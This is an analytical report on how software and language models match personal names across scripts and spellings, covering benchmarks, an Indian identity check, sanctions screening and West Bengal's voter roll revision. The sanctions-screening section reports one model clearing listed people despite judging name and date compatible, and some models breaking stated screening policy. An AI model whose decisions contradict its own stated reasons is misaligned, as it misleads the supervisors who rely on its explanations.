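Putting the transliteration in brackets beside the original name worked better than replacing the name. With English questions, the score was between 0.671 and 0.733, slightly above the score for Devanagari alone. This also leaves the stored name in place.

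A strong current model asked to romanize these names would surely write "Gandhi", because the name appears often in its training data. But with private individuals, one family writes Subham and another Shubham, and a model can't determine from the Devanagari which spelling is on a customer's passport. An agent tidying a customer list or an official digitizing a voter roll may therefore transliterate names into plausible spellings that the people themselves don't use.

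Most people on a customer list, unlike those in Wikidata, are also unknown to the model. To test the effect of this, Gopal and colleagues invented 600 people by recombining parts of Marathi names. With English questions, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 20.6% of true pairs in Devanagari and 25.9% in Latin letters, and rejected nearly every false pair. The gap between the scripts shrank to 5.3 points, but mainly because the model now accepted few pairs in either script. Its 56.3% for notable people in Latin letters probably overstates how well it would do with ordinary customers.

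### Tests of stronger models

The models in this experiment have between 2 and 24 billion parameters and are far less capable than the best current ones. Nobody seems to have published the same test on a leading commercial model. Two other studies from 2026 are fairly similar, though neither has much on Indian scripts.

The larger one uses sanctions lists, which name the people and companies that banks must not serve. Because several governments publish such lists, the same person's name often appears in different spellings. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) released about 755,000 pairs of records from these and similar sources. Analysts had labelled two-thirds of the pairs as matching or not, and the remaining labels were derived automatically from theirs. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.990 and GPT-5.2 Pro 0.988, compared with 0.913 for the existing rule-based matcher.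 Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.955, and the matches it reported were almost always right, but it missed 8% of the true ones.

These scores are weak evidence of how well the models match names across scripts, because only 3.8% of the pairs in the collection involve two scripts. GPT-4o was wrong on 1.6% of all pairs. If all of those mistakes involved two scripts, it would have failed on about 40% of the cross-script pairs and still earned the top score. The real failure rate on those pairs is probably lower, but Smith and colleagues report that the models' remaining errors were concentrated in transliterated names and in small differences between dates or identity numbers. Devanagari, Greek, Hebrew and Thai together account for about 0.06% of the names. The records also contained birth dates, addresses and other details, which Gopal and colleagues had deliberately left out.

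*When Names Cross Scripts* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested models on pairs of names from historical sources on the Mongol world, where one ruler may appear in several languages and scripts. The models could answer "same", "different" or "ambiguous". Given only the names, GPT-5.6 Sol answered "ambiguous" for 95.9% of the 316 pairs and was right about the other 13. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered "ambiguous" for 83.2% and was right about the other 53. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, never answered "ambiguous" and was right 67.1% of the time.

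The researchers then added short descriptions of each person's offices, relatives and dates for 108 of the pairs. With these descriptions, the commercial models got 99% or 100% right. Qwen3-8B got 88% right, and in all 13 of its mistakes it merged two different people. It had answered ten of those 13 correctly when it saw the descriptions without the names, so the similar names apparently led it to ignore evidence it could otherwise use.

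The collection includes five pairs of different people with identical names, such as two people called Oghul Qaimish. Given only the names, no model identified any pair as different people. "Ambiguous" would have been the sensible answer, but Chen and Zhang count it as a failure. Given the descriptions as well, the five models were right in 24 of 25 cases and answered "ambiguous" in the other.

So a stronger model may not favour one answer, yes or no, as Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2b do, at least when it is allowed to withhold judgement. It is unclear whether its scores would also hold up for ordinary people's names in Devanagari, because the Mongol names come from well-studied sources and Chen and Zhang could supply descriptions only where good evidence existed on both sides.

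### An identity check for 250 million users

Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports company with more than 250 million users, has to verify its users' identities. The same user may appear as "Shubham Kumar Singh" on a tax card, "Shubham K Singh" at the bank and "ShubhamKumarSingh" on a scanned electricity bill. Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil (2026), in *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution*, describe the model the company built to decide whether two such names match.

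They first trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to divide about 10,000 Indian names into first, middle and last names. They then trained it to answer yes or no for pairs of names. The company had 20,000 labelled pairs from its past checks and expanded them to more than 50,000 by swapping the two names, reordering their parts and deleting spaces.

The test used another 50,000 real pairs, which the company's own risk team had labelled. No name in it had appeared in training.

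| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letter changes | 57.4% | 75.1% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3 8B with examples in the prompt | 74.3% | 85.2% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o with examples in the prompt | 85.4% | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Llama 3 8B trained on the labelled pairs | 91.2% | 93.3% | 95.9% |
| The same, with the altered copies added | 95.7% | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| The same, with the name-dividing phase first | 99.02% | 99.95% | 98.9% |

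The last three rows are good evidence for training on local names. The altered copies added 4.5 points of accuracy, and the name-dividing phase added another 3.3.

The comparison with GPT-4o is less impressive than it looks. The accuracy, precision and recall figures imply that about 80% of the test pairs were true matches, so a program that always answered yes would have scored about 80%. GPT-4o beat that by only 5 points, and two of the methods in the table did worse. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was also given only instructions and a few examples, while the company's model was trained on thousands of the company's past decisions.

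Some of those decisions are conventions. Chourasia and colleagues list Subham and Shubham as a match, because people romanize the same name differently, and Vipin and Bipin as a non-match, because they are similar-sounding names of different people. But Bengali generally has a "b" where Hindi has a "v", and Bipin is the usual Bengali form of Vipin, so a man from Kolkata could easily be Vipin on one document and Bipin on another. The company may have good reasons for its rule, since a fraudster could exploit a lenient one, but a model that hasn't learned the rule will lose points for a reasonable answer.

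The data are private, so nobody outside the company can check the labels. Chourasia and colleagues also give no results by region, religion, language or community. In their ethics statement, they say the system is designed to reduce bias by handling diverse naming conventions better than rules do, but they give no figures to support this.

A model with an overall recall of 98.9% could still have much lower recall for some groups. If 40,000 of the test pairs were true matches, the model missed about 440 of them. Suppose that 800 of the 40,000 belonged to a community with an unusual way of writing names, and that the model missed a quarter of these, or 200. Overall recall could still be 98.9% if the model missed only 240 of the other 39,200. The paper contains no evidence that this happened, but the published figures can't rule it out.

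The training examples in the first phase divide every name into first, middle and last name fields. Yet Chourasia and colleagues explain that India has no single standard for what belongs in each field, and that a name may contain the father's name, a caste or a village. A man from Tamil Nadu who writes his father's initial before his own name has no last name in this sense, and neither does a person with a single name. Chourasia and colleagues don't explain how their annotators handled such cases.

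The damage from this is probably limited. The finished system reads the whole name and answers yes or no, so it never stores the three fields or changes anyone's record. The phase also clearly helped on average, but there is no figure for people whose names don't have three parts. The company could produce one by sorting its test pairs into a few kinds of name.

Before the new system, a contractor checked ambiguous pairs by hand. The company has ended this review, which saves it more than $500,000 a year. A single threshold now divides all pairs into matches and non-matches, without Fellegi and Sunter's middle category, the "possible link" that a person must resolve. Chourasia and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on their validation data. As the Devanagari results show, a threshold that is best on average can be too high or too low for a particular group of names.

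Very few false matches get through, about 20 among the 50,000 test pairs at the published precision. The burden falls on users whose true matches the model rejects, because they have to contact customer service. They are fewer than 1% of users, according to Chourasia and colleagues. One percent of 250 million users would be 2.5 million people, though the company doesn't necessarily check every user in this way. Some of the rejected users will presumably give up instead of getting the mistake corrected.

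All the names in the paper's examples are in Latin letters. The system handles names that have already been transliterated, where two clerks may have romanized the same name differently. Its 99% figure doesn't measure how well it matches a name in Devanagari with one in Latin.

### Screening customers against sanctions lists

The consequences of matching errors are different in sanctions screening. A bank that misses a match may break the law by serving a listed person, while a false match delays an innocent customer's payment. Banks have therefore used loose string comparisons that produce many false alarms, and paid people to clear them.

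In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) of the Federal Reserve compared four large language models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, with several string-comparison methods. On average, the models produced 92% fewer false alarms than the best of these methods and found 11% more of the true matches.

This is strong evidence for organization names and street addresses in ten countries that use the Latin alphabet, but it doesn't cover the names that cause banks the most trouble. They left out personal names because the US sanctions list contains so many transliterated ones. They also warn that normalization is less reliable for names from Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, the most common origins on that list.

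The test variants, which GPT-4o helped to write, also follow a convention that suits companies better than people. In this data, "Mellot Insurance Corp." counts as a different organization from "Mellat Insurance Company", but a changed vowel in a personal name is often just another romanization. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (2025) describes a screening agent that takes advice from people. In one example, the agent compares a customer called Khalid Sheikh Al-Maktoum with a listed "Al Maktum, Khalid S.", also known as Khaled Al Maktoom. It treats the three spellings of the surname as common variants and marks the pair as a potential high-risk match.

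Allen and Hatfield found that the choice of threshold hardly mattered, because the models scored most pairs near 0 or near 100. They suggest that a bank could set a very high threshold without losing many matches. In the Devanagari experiment, Qwen2.5-7B also separated true pairs from false ones fairly well, but a change of script moved nearly all the true pairs to the wrong side of the threshold. A bank would need to check the scores for transliterated names separately before setting a very high threshold.

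*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, November 2026) tests personal names. Huyut took 7,103 entries for people on the British and EU sanctions lists and created 12,200 artificial bank customers. Of these, 1,200 were listed people, some with their names spelled as a Turkish bank might spell them. For example, Abd al-Rahman became Abdurrahman.

Screening began with a string comparison that searched the lists and raised alerts. A language model then read each alert together with a written policy, and either cleared the customer or passed the case to an investigator. The policy allowed clearance only on clear evidence that the customer was not the listed person. It treated names that differed only in transliteration or word order as the same, and did not count small discrepancies in a birth date, such as a swapped day and month, as a conflict.

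The three open models greatly reduced the investigators' work. A simple rule that cleared customers only when their birth dates conflicted would have sent them 24.4 innocent people for every 1,000 customers. The models sent between 0.6 and 16.9. But they also cleared about 2% of the listed people who had raised an alert, each for its own reasons:

- DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrongly cleared 21 people, in 18 cases because it called a small discrepancy in the birth date a conflict.
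- Gemma-4-31b wrongly cleared 17, and in 11 cases claimed that the names were different. Most of these were changes of word order or typing errors.
- Qwen3.8-flash-next wrongly cleared 24. In 17 cases it had judged the name and the date compatible, and then cleared the customer anyway.

The first two models broke conventions stated in the policy. The third model's error is harder to catch, because a supervisor who read only its explanation would find nothing wrong. Huyut suggests automatically checking each decision against the reasons given for it, and using a rule to handle the dates.

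Gemma-4-31b's tendency to judge that names refer to different people is also the reverse of what Gemma-2-2b did with Marathi questions. A bank can't use an earlier model to predict which answer a later model in the same family will favor.

Like Rayyan, this test had a fault in its data. A programming error had given 21 of the listed customers a birth date that conflicted with the list. Twenty of them raised an alert, which the rule correctly cleared, but the scoring counted these 20 as dangerous misses. This made the models look about as safe as the rule. Without the 21 customers, the rule missed nobody, and none of the models met the safety standard Huyut had set in advance, which allowed them to miss at most 2 percentage points more than the rule. Huyut found the error by asking why the rule had missed anyone, since its design should have made that impossible.

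The initial string comparison missed more listed people than the language models did. It raised an alert for every listed person whose name was spelled exactly as on the list, but for only 69.0% of those with a Turkish spelling of an Arabic name and 90.5% of those with a Turkish spelling of a name in Cyrillic. Adding a search by meaning, which could also use the names in their original script, raised these figures to 74.0% and 96.0%. With the string comparison alone, 83 of the 1,200 listed people raised no alert, and 62 of them had Turkish spellings of Arabic names. The language models wrongly cleared between 17 and 24 listed people. Improving the models can't recover the 83, because records that raise no alert are never passed to them.

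## The West Bengal voter roll revision of 2025–26

The revision of the voter roll in West Bengal, an Indian state, flagged many people it should not have, whereas the first search in Huyut's sanctions test missed many people it should have found. In December 2025, software compared the state's voters with a roll from 2002 and flagged about 13 million of them, more than one in six. At least half of the flagged voters had a mismatched name. Election officers, then serving judges, and then retired judges have worked through the flags, and most of the resulting appeals are still undecided.

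The Election Commission of India began its Special Intensive Revision of voter rolls in Bihar in mid-2025 and extended it to West Bengal that autumn. The Commission argued that it had to remove dead and duplicate voters and record migration, as Mohan reported in the April 2026 Straits Times article *India voter register deletions spark outrage over AI use and poll fairness*.

Indian sources count in lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million). For example, the Supreme Court of India's order of 19 January in *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India* (2026) puts the number of voters with discrepancies at about 1.36 crore, which is 136 lakh or 13.6 million.

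### From a paper roll to a flag

The Reporters' Collective, an Indian investigative news organization, reconstructed the process from internal records and interviews with election officials:

1. The Commission digitized the paper rolls of 2002, most of which were in Bengali.
2. Software turned the Bengali entries into English.
3. Each voter filled in a form and cited an entry in the 2002 roll, either their own or an older relative's. Local officers typed the forms into a database.
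4. Software linked the voter to the cited entry and compared the two.

About 3.2 million voters had no link to the old roll. The Commission called them "unmapped" and summoned them to hearings, where they had to show one of 13 documents. The Commission had promised that voters with a link would need no documents. But weeks before the draft rolls came out, it activated a program that looked for "logical discrepancies" among the linked voters, and around the new year it decided to summon the voters the program had flagged too.

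Digitization could introduce errors before any records were compared. *In West Bengal, Errors, Opacity & A Skew Against Muslim Voters* (Upadhaya, 2026) describes a man whom the database listed as "Rejanul Karim Tarafdar pata Abdul Naim Tarafdar". "Pita" is Bengali for father, so the digitization had changed the word to "pata" and attached the father's name to the son's.

The economist and Nobel laureate Amartya Sen received a notice because the database listed his mother as less than 15 years older than him. The Wire, an Indian news site, suggests that the software read a Bengali 4 (৪) as a Western 8, which it closely resembles. That mistake changes an age by 4 years or by 40, depending on whether the digit is in the ones or tens place.

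Nobody seems to have measured how common such mistakes were. In an internal letter of 29 December, the state's chief electoral office admitted "sporadic errors" in converting the 2002 rolls. A senior state-level official told The Reporters' Collective that he didn't know whether the digitization was 95% or 60% accurate. Even 95% accuracy, if it applied to names, would produce about 3.4 million false mismatches among West Bengal's 68 million linked voters.

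### The rules and the families they fit

The software applied fixed rules to each link. Every rule depends on a convention about how people write names or on an expectation about families:

| The software flags a voter if | This catches only errors if | A valid record that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| the relative's name differs from the 2002 entry | every name has one English spelling, and the software produces it | a father who is Mohammed in one list and Md in the other |
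| more than six voters cite the same ancestor | nobody has more than six descendants who cite them | seven adult children of one man |
| a parent is less than 15 years older | nobody has a child before 15, and both ages are right | a mother who gave birth at 14 |
| a parent is more than 45 (or 50) years older | nobody has a child after that age | a man who became a father at 52 |
| a grandparent is less than 40 years older | two generations always span at least 40 years | a woman who had a daughter at 18, who had a child at 19 |
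| the voter's gender does not fit the name | names reveal gender | a woman whose name the software treats as male |

Sources disagree about the upper age limit for parents. The Reporters' Collective and Mohan give 45 years, while the court's January order and Free Press Journal's *Election Commission Of India Gives Breakup Of 91.46 Lakh 'Logical Discrepancy' Cases* give 50. The Commission adjusted the software repeatedly during the revision, so both figures may have been right at different times.

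The age rules also conflict with each other. If a woman had a child at 16, and that child also had a child at 16, both of them pass the test for parents. But the woman fails the test for grandparents, because she is only 32 years older than her grandchild.

The Commission defended the rule about six voters by pointing to extreme cases, including one person to whom 389 voters had linked themselves. Such cases deserve investigation, but they account for few of the flags. The Commission's own figures, quoted in The Wire, show that 8,682 people had more than ten voters linked to them, 50 of these had more than 20, and seven had more than 100. Even if every group was as large as its range allows, these groups would account for only about 180,000 of the 2.36 million voters the rule flagged. More than nine in ten flagged voters must therefore have belonged to groups of seven to ten, a size a large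 family can easily reach. A limit of ten would have caught all the extreme cases and spared most of these families.

### Why spelling caused so many flags

Xalxo is a common surname among the Oraon, a tribal community. Most of them spell it that way in English, but the software transliterated the Bengali spelling as Khalkho and then found a mismatch. Gopal and colleagues had the same problem with Devanagari, where automatic transliteration rarely produced the spelling people use.

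Other differences arose because people changed how they wrote their own names. Over twenty years, a Mohammed may become Md, a Sheikh may become Sk, and a Chattopadhyay may start to write Chatterjee, another form of the same surname. The software flagged these changes too. At a Supreme Court hearing on 9 February, Justice Joymalya Bagchi mentioned voters who had received notices because "Kumar", often a middle name in Bengal, was missing from one record. He thought the software had cast "a much wider net" (Jain, *West Bengal SIR*, 2026).

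A more tolerant comparison would have helped with only some of these names. Here is how many letters a person would have to change, add or drop to turn one form into the other:

| Two forms of one name | Letters |
|---|---|
| Dutta, Datta | 1 |
| Archana, Archhana | 1 |
| Rai, Roy | 2 |
| Dwivedi, Dibedi | 2 |
| Xalxo, Khalkho | 4 |
| Sheikh, Sk | 4 |
| Mohammed, Md | 6 |
| Chattopadhyay, Chatterjee | 8 |

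Tolerating a one-letter difference would match Dutta with Datta. Tolerating two would also match Rai with Roy, but it would wrongly match the unrelated surnames Rai and Das. Matching Mohammed with Md requires a list of equivalent forms, and a fairly short list would probably have covered the most common pairs. It is unclear how much difference the software tolerated, but one local officer told The Reporters' Collective that he had delivered notices even when the names differed by a single syllable.

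The Supreme Court came close to dealing with this problem directly. Mamata Banerjee, the state's chief minister, asked it to have the Commission withdraw every notice that rested only on a name mismatch. At the 4 February hearing, the judges seemed to accept the linguistic argument (Roy 2026, *Send Name Discrepancy Notices Carefully*). Chief Justice Surya Kant brought up Dutta and Datta himself, and Bagchi pointed out that Bengali speakers would call the Commission's lawyer, Mr Dwivedi, "Mr Dibedi".

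But Kant considered a general withdrawal impractical and suggested that the state lend the Commission a team to explain local spellings. A withdrawal would also have cleared anyone who had falsely claimed a stranger as a father. Without one, though, officials had to deal with the same few spelling conventions separately for millions of people.

### Whether the software was AI

Some local officers blamed the errors on AI, and Mohan calls the program an AI-based algorithm, but there is little evidence for this. The rules about ages and family size require only simple arithmetic. Software that reads scanned pages often uses machine learning, and the program that converted the Bengali names may have too, but the Commission hasn't disclosed how either worked. Nothing published so far indicates that the Commission used a language model.

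Mohan also writes that the Supreme Court criticized opaque AI software. The judges criticized the software's standards at hearings, but the court's written orders of 19 January, 20 February, 10 March and 13 April do not mention AI. "Matching software with fixed rules" is a safer description than "AI software". The case still matters for AI agents because an agent given the same rules and converted names would flag the same voters.

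The Commission had good reason to be cautious about such tools. During the earlier revision in Bihar, it told the Supreme Court that software for finding duplicate voters varied in accuracy and that many suspected duplicates were actually different people. It dropped that software, then activated the discrepancy program a few months later. The Reporters' Collective found no written manual for the program and no written instructions on what evidence should clear a flagged voter.

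### How many voters, and how many because of names

The published counts differ by date and source:

| Date | Voters flagged for discrepancies | Flagged for a name | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | 13.1 million | not given | The Reporters' Collective |
| Early January 2026 | 9.15 million, down from 13.6 million | 5.1 million | Free Press Journal |
| 19 January | about 13.6 million | not given | Supreme Court of India |
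| January | 13.4 million | 8.5 million (father's name) | The Wire |
| 4 February | 13.6 million | almost 7 million | Banerjee's lawyer, in Roy |

The fall in early January followed a review of the first list, but nobody published an explanation of how officials had resolved more than four million cases in a few weeks. The January court order gives the higher figure again, so either the reduction didn't last or the court received the older number.

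Between 51% and 63% of the flagged voters were flagged over names, depending on the source. The Wire's figure covers only fathers' names. Its five largest categories add up to 15.2 million, more than its total of 13.4 million voters, so some people must have been flagged in more than one category. Withdrawing the notices based only on names would therefore have helped fewer than 8.5 million people, though probably several million.

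### Officers who signed thousands of notices a day

Only a constituency's registration officer may finalize its voter list. The Commission told the Supreme Court that notices were not generated automatically and that officers were signing them "after application of mind", using the information available to them and reports from booth-level officers, the local staff who deal with voters directly.

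The Reporters' Collective interviewed two registration officers, one in Kolkata and one in Nadia district. Each was signing 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day with a few deputies. If four people shared 4,000 notices over a ten-hour day, they would have 36 seconds for each notice, which is too little time to find and read a 2002 entry in Bengali. West Bengal has 294 constituencies and the court counted about 14 million notices, so the average officer had almost 48,000 to sign.

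A senior official said that, in practice, the officer opened the Commission's software, saw how many discrepancy notices it had generated for one part of the constituency, and gave the command to print them. The official wouldn't say whether this amounted to applying one's mind, calling it "a question of degree". The Commission's statement may be literally true, because a person did give the command and sign. But it describes a judgement about each voter, and by the officers' accounts, they had almost no time to make one. The Commission did not answer the reporters' questions before publication.

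Officials told newspapers that booth-level officers would settle minor errors themselves, but the officers whom reporters met hadn't been doing so. One thought half of the people summoned in his area could have stayed at home if he had been allowed to choose. Another didn't want to take the risk, which is understandable, because an officer might be blamed for wrongly clearing a voter but lost nothing if a voter was summoned unnecessarily. A notice could be expensive for the voter. Upadhaya describes Sheik Afsar Ali, a tailor in Kolkata, who travelled over 100 km to his hearing, spent nearly 1,000 rupees and lost a day's pay.

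The hearings soon fell behind schedule. By 24 January, four weeks after the first summonses, officials had prepared more than 15 million notices and delivered 9.5 million, and about 3 million people had attended. Nearly 12 million hearings remained in the three weeks before the final roll was due, so officials would have needed to work more than five times as fast to finish on time.

On 19 January, the Supreme Court had ordered officials to display the lists of flagged voters in local offices, accept documents through a representative, give receipts, and allow at least ten more days after displaying the lists. These steps made the hearings fairer for individual voters but did not reduce the number of cases.

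### Judges take over the review

By February, the Commission and the state government were blaming each other and disagreed about whether the state had supplied officers of high enough rank. The Commission had brought in observers to supervise the officers. On 20 February, the Supreme Court of India noted a "trust deficit" between the two and, with their agreement, handed the pending cases to serving and former judges.

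Four days later, about 8 million cases still needed checking, which would have taken the available judges nearly 80 days, according to Supreme Court Observer's *West Bengal SIR*. The court therefore brought in more judges from two neighbouring states. The Commission published its final roll on 28 February with 6.01 million voters still "under adjudication".

The Supreme Court of India recorded on 10 March that more than 700 judges were working on the cases, including on Sundays. By the first week of April, they had decided more than 6 million objections. Each judge averaged about 8,600 in roughly six weeks, or about 200 a day, which allows three and a half minutes per case in a twelve-hour day. The judges were more independent than the election officers and had more time per case, but not enough to investigate a disputed family tree.

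They found about 3.2 million of the voters eligible and left 2.7 million off the roll, according to state election office figures cited in Mohan. Faridul Islam, a fashion designer who had voted 15 times and whose name appeared on the voter list as "Fa. Ridul", was among those who stayed off.

The revision removed 9.1 million names. About 5.8 million of these were already gone from the December draft roll, mostly because officials believed that the voters were dead, had moved or appeared twice, so at most 3.3 million deletions can have come from the notices. Even if all of those deletions were correct, fewer than one notice in four identified an ineligible voter. A low success rate can be acceptable in a first screening if the later checks are careful and place little burden on people. In West Bengal the later checks were hurried, and a voter who failed them could lose the vote.

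### The appeals

On 10 March, the Supreme Court of India ordered that former judges hear appeals. Their 19 tribunals opened on 13 April, ten days before voting began in the state election. More than 3.4 million appeals were already waiting. That day, the court ruled that voters who won their appeals in time must be allowed to vote, but that a pending appeal gave no right to vote. Otherwise, it reasoned, people who had appealed against someone else's inclusion could demand that the person not vote until the tribunal decided.

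The court also wrote in the order that the judges' verification in the earlier review "displaces the presumption of correctness" that came with being on the old roll. This is a strong conclusion to draw from decisions made at a rate of about 200 a day.

The court upheld the method in general on 27 May, when it ruled that the revision in Bihar was constitutional and proportionate (Supreme Court Observer, *Supreme Court backs Bihar SIR exercise*). In August it said that removal from the roll does not in itself end other rights of citizenship (Jain, *Bihar SIR Judgment Clarifies That Electoral Roll Exclusion Won't Result In Loss*, 2026). Lawyers for deleted voters say that some of these voters have nevertheless had trouble getting subsidized food. The court told the lawyers to take that complaint to the Calcutta High Court (Roy, *West Bengal SIR*).

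In its latest order, dated 23 November, the court told the tribunals to hear deleted voters' appeals first and to put off appeals against people's inclusion, Roy reports. It also told the Commission to add tribunals and gave priority to voters in Kolkata, where city elections are coming up. By then there were 3.83 million appeals, 2.22 million of them from people who wanted their names restored (Hindustan Times' *Deleted voters' appeals to get priority, Supreme Court tells Bengal SIR tribunals* (2026)).

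Tribunals had decided only about 100,000 appeals, about 93% of them in favour of deleted voters, according to the voters' lawyer in Free Press Journal's *West Bengal SIR*. If these figures are right, many of the judges' deletions were mistakes. But the 93% may not apply to the remaining appeals, because tribunals may have started with the clearest cases. In June, for instance, the Supreme Court asked for an early hearing for a deleted lawyer who seemed to be a genuine citizen (Shrivastava (2026), in *West Bengal SIR*).

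The tribunals took more than seven months to decide 100,000 appeals. At that rate, deciding the appeals from deleted voters alone would take more than a decade.

Even the make-up of the appeals is uncertain. According to Jain, the court heard in August that 80% of them challenged somebody's inclusion, but the November figures imply 42%. At least 3.4 million appeals have been on file since April, so 80% would be at least 2.7 million, while the November count of challenges to inclusion was 1.61 million. Both figures can be right only if people withdrew about a million appeals or officials reclassified them.

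### Who received the flags

Three of the state's 23 districts had 42% of the cases under adjudication after the February roll. Murshidabad had 1.10 million, Malda 0.83 million and North 24 Parganas 0.59 million. According to Upadhaya, Muslims make up 66%, 51% and 26% of these districts' populations, respectively. The case counts are raw, so they partly reflect how many people live in each district.

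The Wire compared rates across districts instead. The share of voters flagged under the six-voter rule had a correlation of 0.80 with the Muslim share of the population, where 1 would be a perfect positive correlation. The share flagged because a parent was less than 15 years older than their child had a correlation of 0.64 with the share of people from officially recognized tribes. Name mismatches were most concentrated in the northern hill and tribal districts and in districts with many Muslims.

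These correlations describe districts, so they can't show which people within a district were flagged. The first correlation would also appear if the software worked as designed and Muslim families were larger on average. It is therefore better evidence that the rule suits only some families than that the software made mistakes.

Voters in Murshidabad and Malda were unusually successful at proving their link to the 2002 roll, but this explains little of their high flag rate under the six-voter rule. The Wire's figures show that only 2.0% of voters in Murshidabad and 1.8% in Malda had no link, compared with nearly 10% in some constituencies elsewhere. Only linked voters could break the discrepancy rules, so slightly more voters in these two districts could be flagged. But an increase in the linked share from 90% to 98% could raise the number of flags by only about 9%, while the rate under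 the six-voter rule in these districts was triple the state average.

The Sabar Institute, a Kolkata think tank, provides more direct evidence from within the Bhabanipur constituency. Muslims are about 20% of the population there but were 56.65% of the voters under adjudication. If their share of voters is also 20%, a Muslim voter was about five times as likely as another voter to be under adjudication. Indian voter rolls don't record religion, so the institute presumably inferred it from names, which would introduce some errors but probably not enough to explain such a large gap. The study covers only one of 294 constituencies.

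Ashin Chakraborty, a researcher at the institute, told Mohan that the earlier deletions of dead, absent and duplicate voters had shown no trend across communities. The pattern appeared only after the Commission introduced the discrepancy rules, which suggests that the rules, or how officials applied them, caused it. However, the article gives no rates for the two stages.

The figures for women are harder to interpret. In March, Upadhaya reported the institute's finding that women were 53.6% of deleted voters. A few weeks later, Mohan reported that the institute had found almost 62%. For both to be right, women would have to be about 82% of the 2.7 million voters whom the judges removed in between. That seems high, so the two figures may cover different groups. Some excess of women is plausible, though, because the names Khatun, Begum and Bibi often change between documents. Mohan describes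 women who had Khatun in one record and Begum or Bibi in another.

None of these analyses can separate the possible causes:

- Some communities' names vary more in spelling. In the hills, Tshering may also appear as Shering, and a person may use the clan names Subba and Limbu interchangeably.
- Family size and early marriage differ between groups, and several rules test for exactly these things.
- Younger voters were not on the 2002 roll, so they had to cite a relative. The rules about parents' names and ages then applied to them, which would produce more flags in a district with a younger population.
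- Families who migrated or moved after 2002 are less likely to have a link at all.
- Officials decided which flags to drop. If officers in one district dropped 60% of the trivial mismatches and officers in another dropped 10%, the second district would end up with more than twice as many cases from the same software output.

Critics say the Commission targeted Muslims, while the Commission presents the rules as a neutral search for errors. The published figures strongly suggest that the burden was unequal, but they can't show what anyone intended. A rule can create an unequal burden without any intent when it fits one group's names and families better than another's.

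To measure each cause, researchers would need to know which rule flagged each voter, whether an officer reviewed the flag, and what the judges and tribunals decided. The Commission presumably holds most of this information, but it hasn't published it in a form that allows this analysis.

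## Audits that compare matching errors between groups

Audits of matching software use records whose true links the auditor already knows. The auditor can therefore run the software, count the false merges and missed matches in each group, and compare the rates, which was not possible with the West Bengal figures.

Most published audits cover software older than today's language models. But the way match weights are calculated already predicts which groups should have more errors, and what kind.

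### Why one set of weights treats groups differently

Suppose that, for most people in a list, surnames agree in 95% of record pairs that belong to the same person and in 1% of pairs that belong to different people. Under Fellegi and Sunter's method, agreement then adds 6.57 to a pair's score and disagreement subtracts 4.31. These weights are fair only for people whose surnames agree at those rates.

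In some communities spelling varies more, and surnames may agree in only 70% of true pairs. In others, a few surnames are very common. About one in five South Koreans is called Kim, so on a list of Koreans, a stranger has a one-in-five chance of sharing that name. The fair weights are quite different:

| | Most of the list | Variable spelling | The surname Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of agreement in a true pair (m) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
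| Chance of agreement between strangers (u) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Fair weight for agreement | 6.57 | 6.13 | 2.25 |
| Fair weight for disagreement | −4.31 | −1.72 | −4.00 |

Variable spelling mainly changes the penalty for disagreement, from −4.31 to −1.72. A program that still subtracts 4.31 makes the odds of a match six times too low for the 30% of the community's true pairs whose spellings differ.

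A common surname mainly reduces how much a surname match should add to the score for a pair of records. A program that adds 6.57 when it should add 2.25 makes the odds that the records match 20 times too high.

The general weight can cause missed matches when surname spellings vary and false merges when surnames are common. Suppose the threshold is 7, and a woman whose surname is spelled differently in two lists has other evidence that adds up to 9. The general weight lowers her score to 4.69, so the program misses the match, while the fair weight would give her 7.28. If two strangers called Kim have other evidence that adds up to 2, the general weight raises their score to 8.57 and the program merges them. The fair weight would give them 4.25, which is below the threshold.

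Estimating the weights from the list itself hardly helps a small group. If a tenth of the true pairs come from the community with variable spelling, the overall rate of agreement is 92.5%, and the penalty shrinks only to −3.72. Common surnames affect the weights even less. If a community makes up a tenth of a list, only one random pair in a hundred contains two of its members. Even if each of those pairs had a one-in-five chance of agreeing, u would rise from 0.01 to only about 0.012, and the weight for agreement would still be 6.32.

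Fellegi and Sunter proposed giving less weight to agreement on a common name, and Splink offers this as an option. The adjustment requires no information about anyone's ethnicity, but it usually relies on how common a name is in the whole list. If Koreans are a tenth of the list, Kims are 2% of it, and agreement on Kim gets a weight of 5.57. But surname and forename aren't independent, so when the forenames already suggest that both people are Korean, the fair weight is still 2.25.

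Marriage also lowers the agreement rate for women who change their surnames. *Causal Secondary Analysis of Linked Data in the Presence of Mismatch Error* (2025) includes this effect in a simulation that assumes about 80% of women take a spouse's name. The simulation also assumes that linkage is harder for many minority groups because name comparisons tend to suit English names. Both assumptions are reasonable, but a simulation can't confirm them.

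### What a false merge did to Sergio Ramirez

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer ordered a credit report from TransUnion, a large US credit bureau, and it contained an alert that his name matched one on the government's sanctions list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The dealer refused to sell him the car, and his wife bought it in her own name.

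TransUnion had compared only first and last names. The listed men were Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre and Sergio Alberto Ramirez Rivera, and the comparison ignored their second given names and second family names. It also ignored birth dates, which would have ruled out a match.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses had suffered a concrete injury from the false alerts. The other 6,332 also had misleading alerts in their files but couldn't claim damages for them in federal court. A false merge can therefore stay in a person's file without giving them a claim, and they may not learn about it until a business acts on it.

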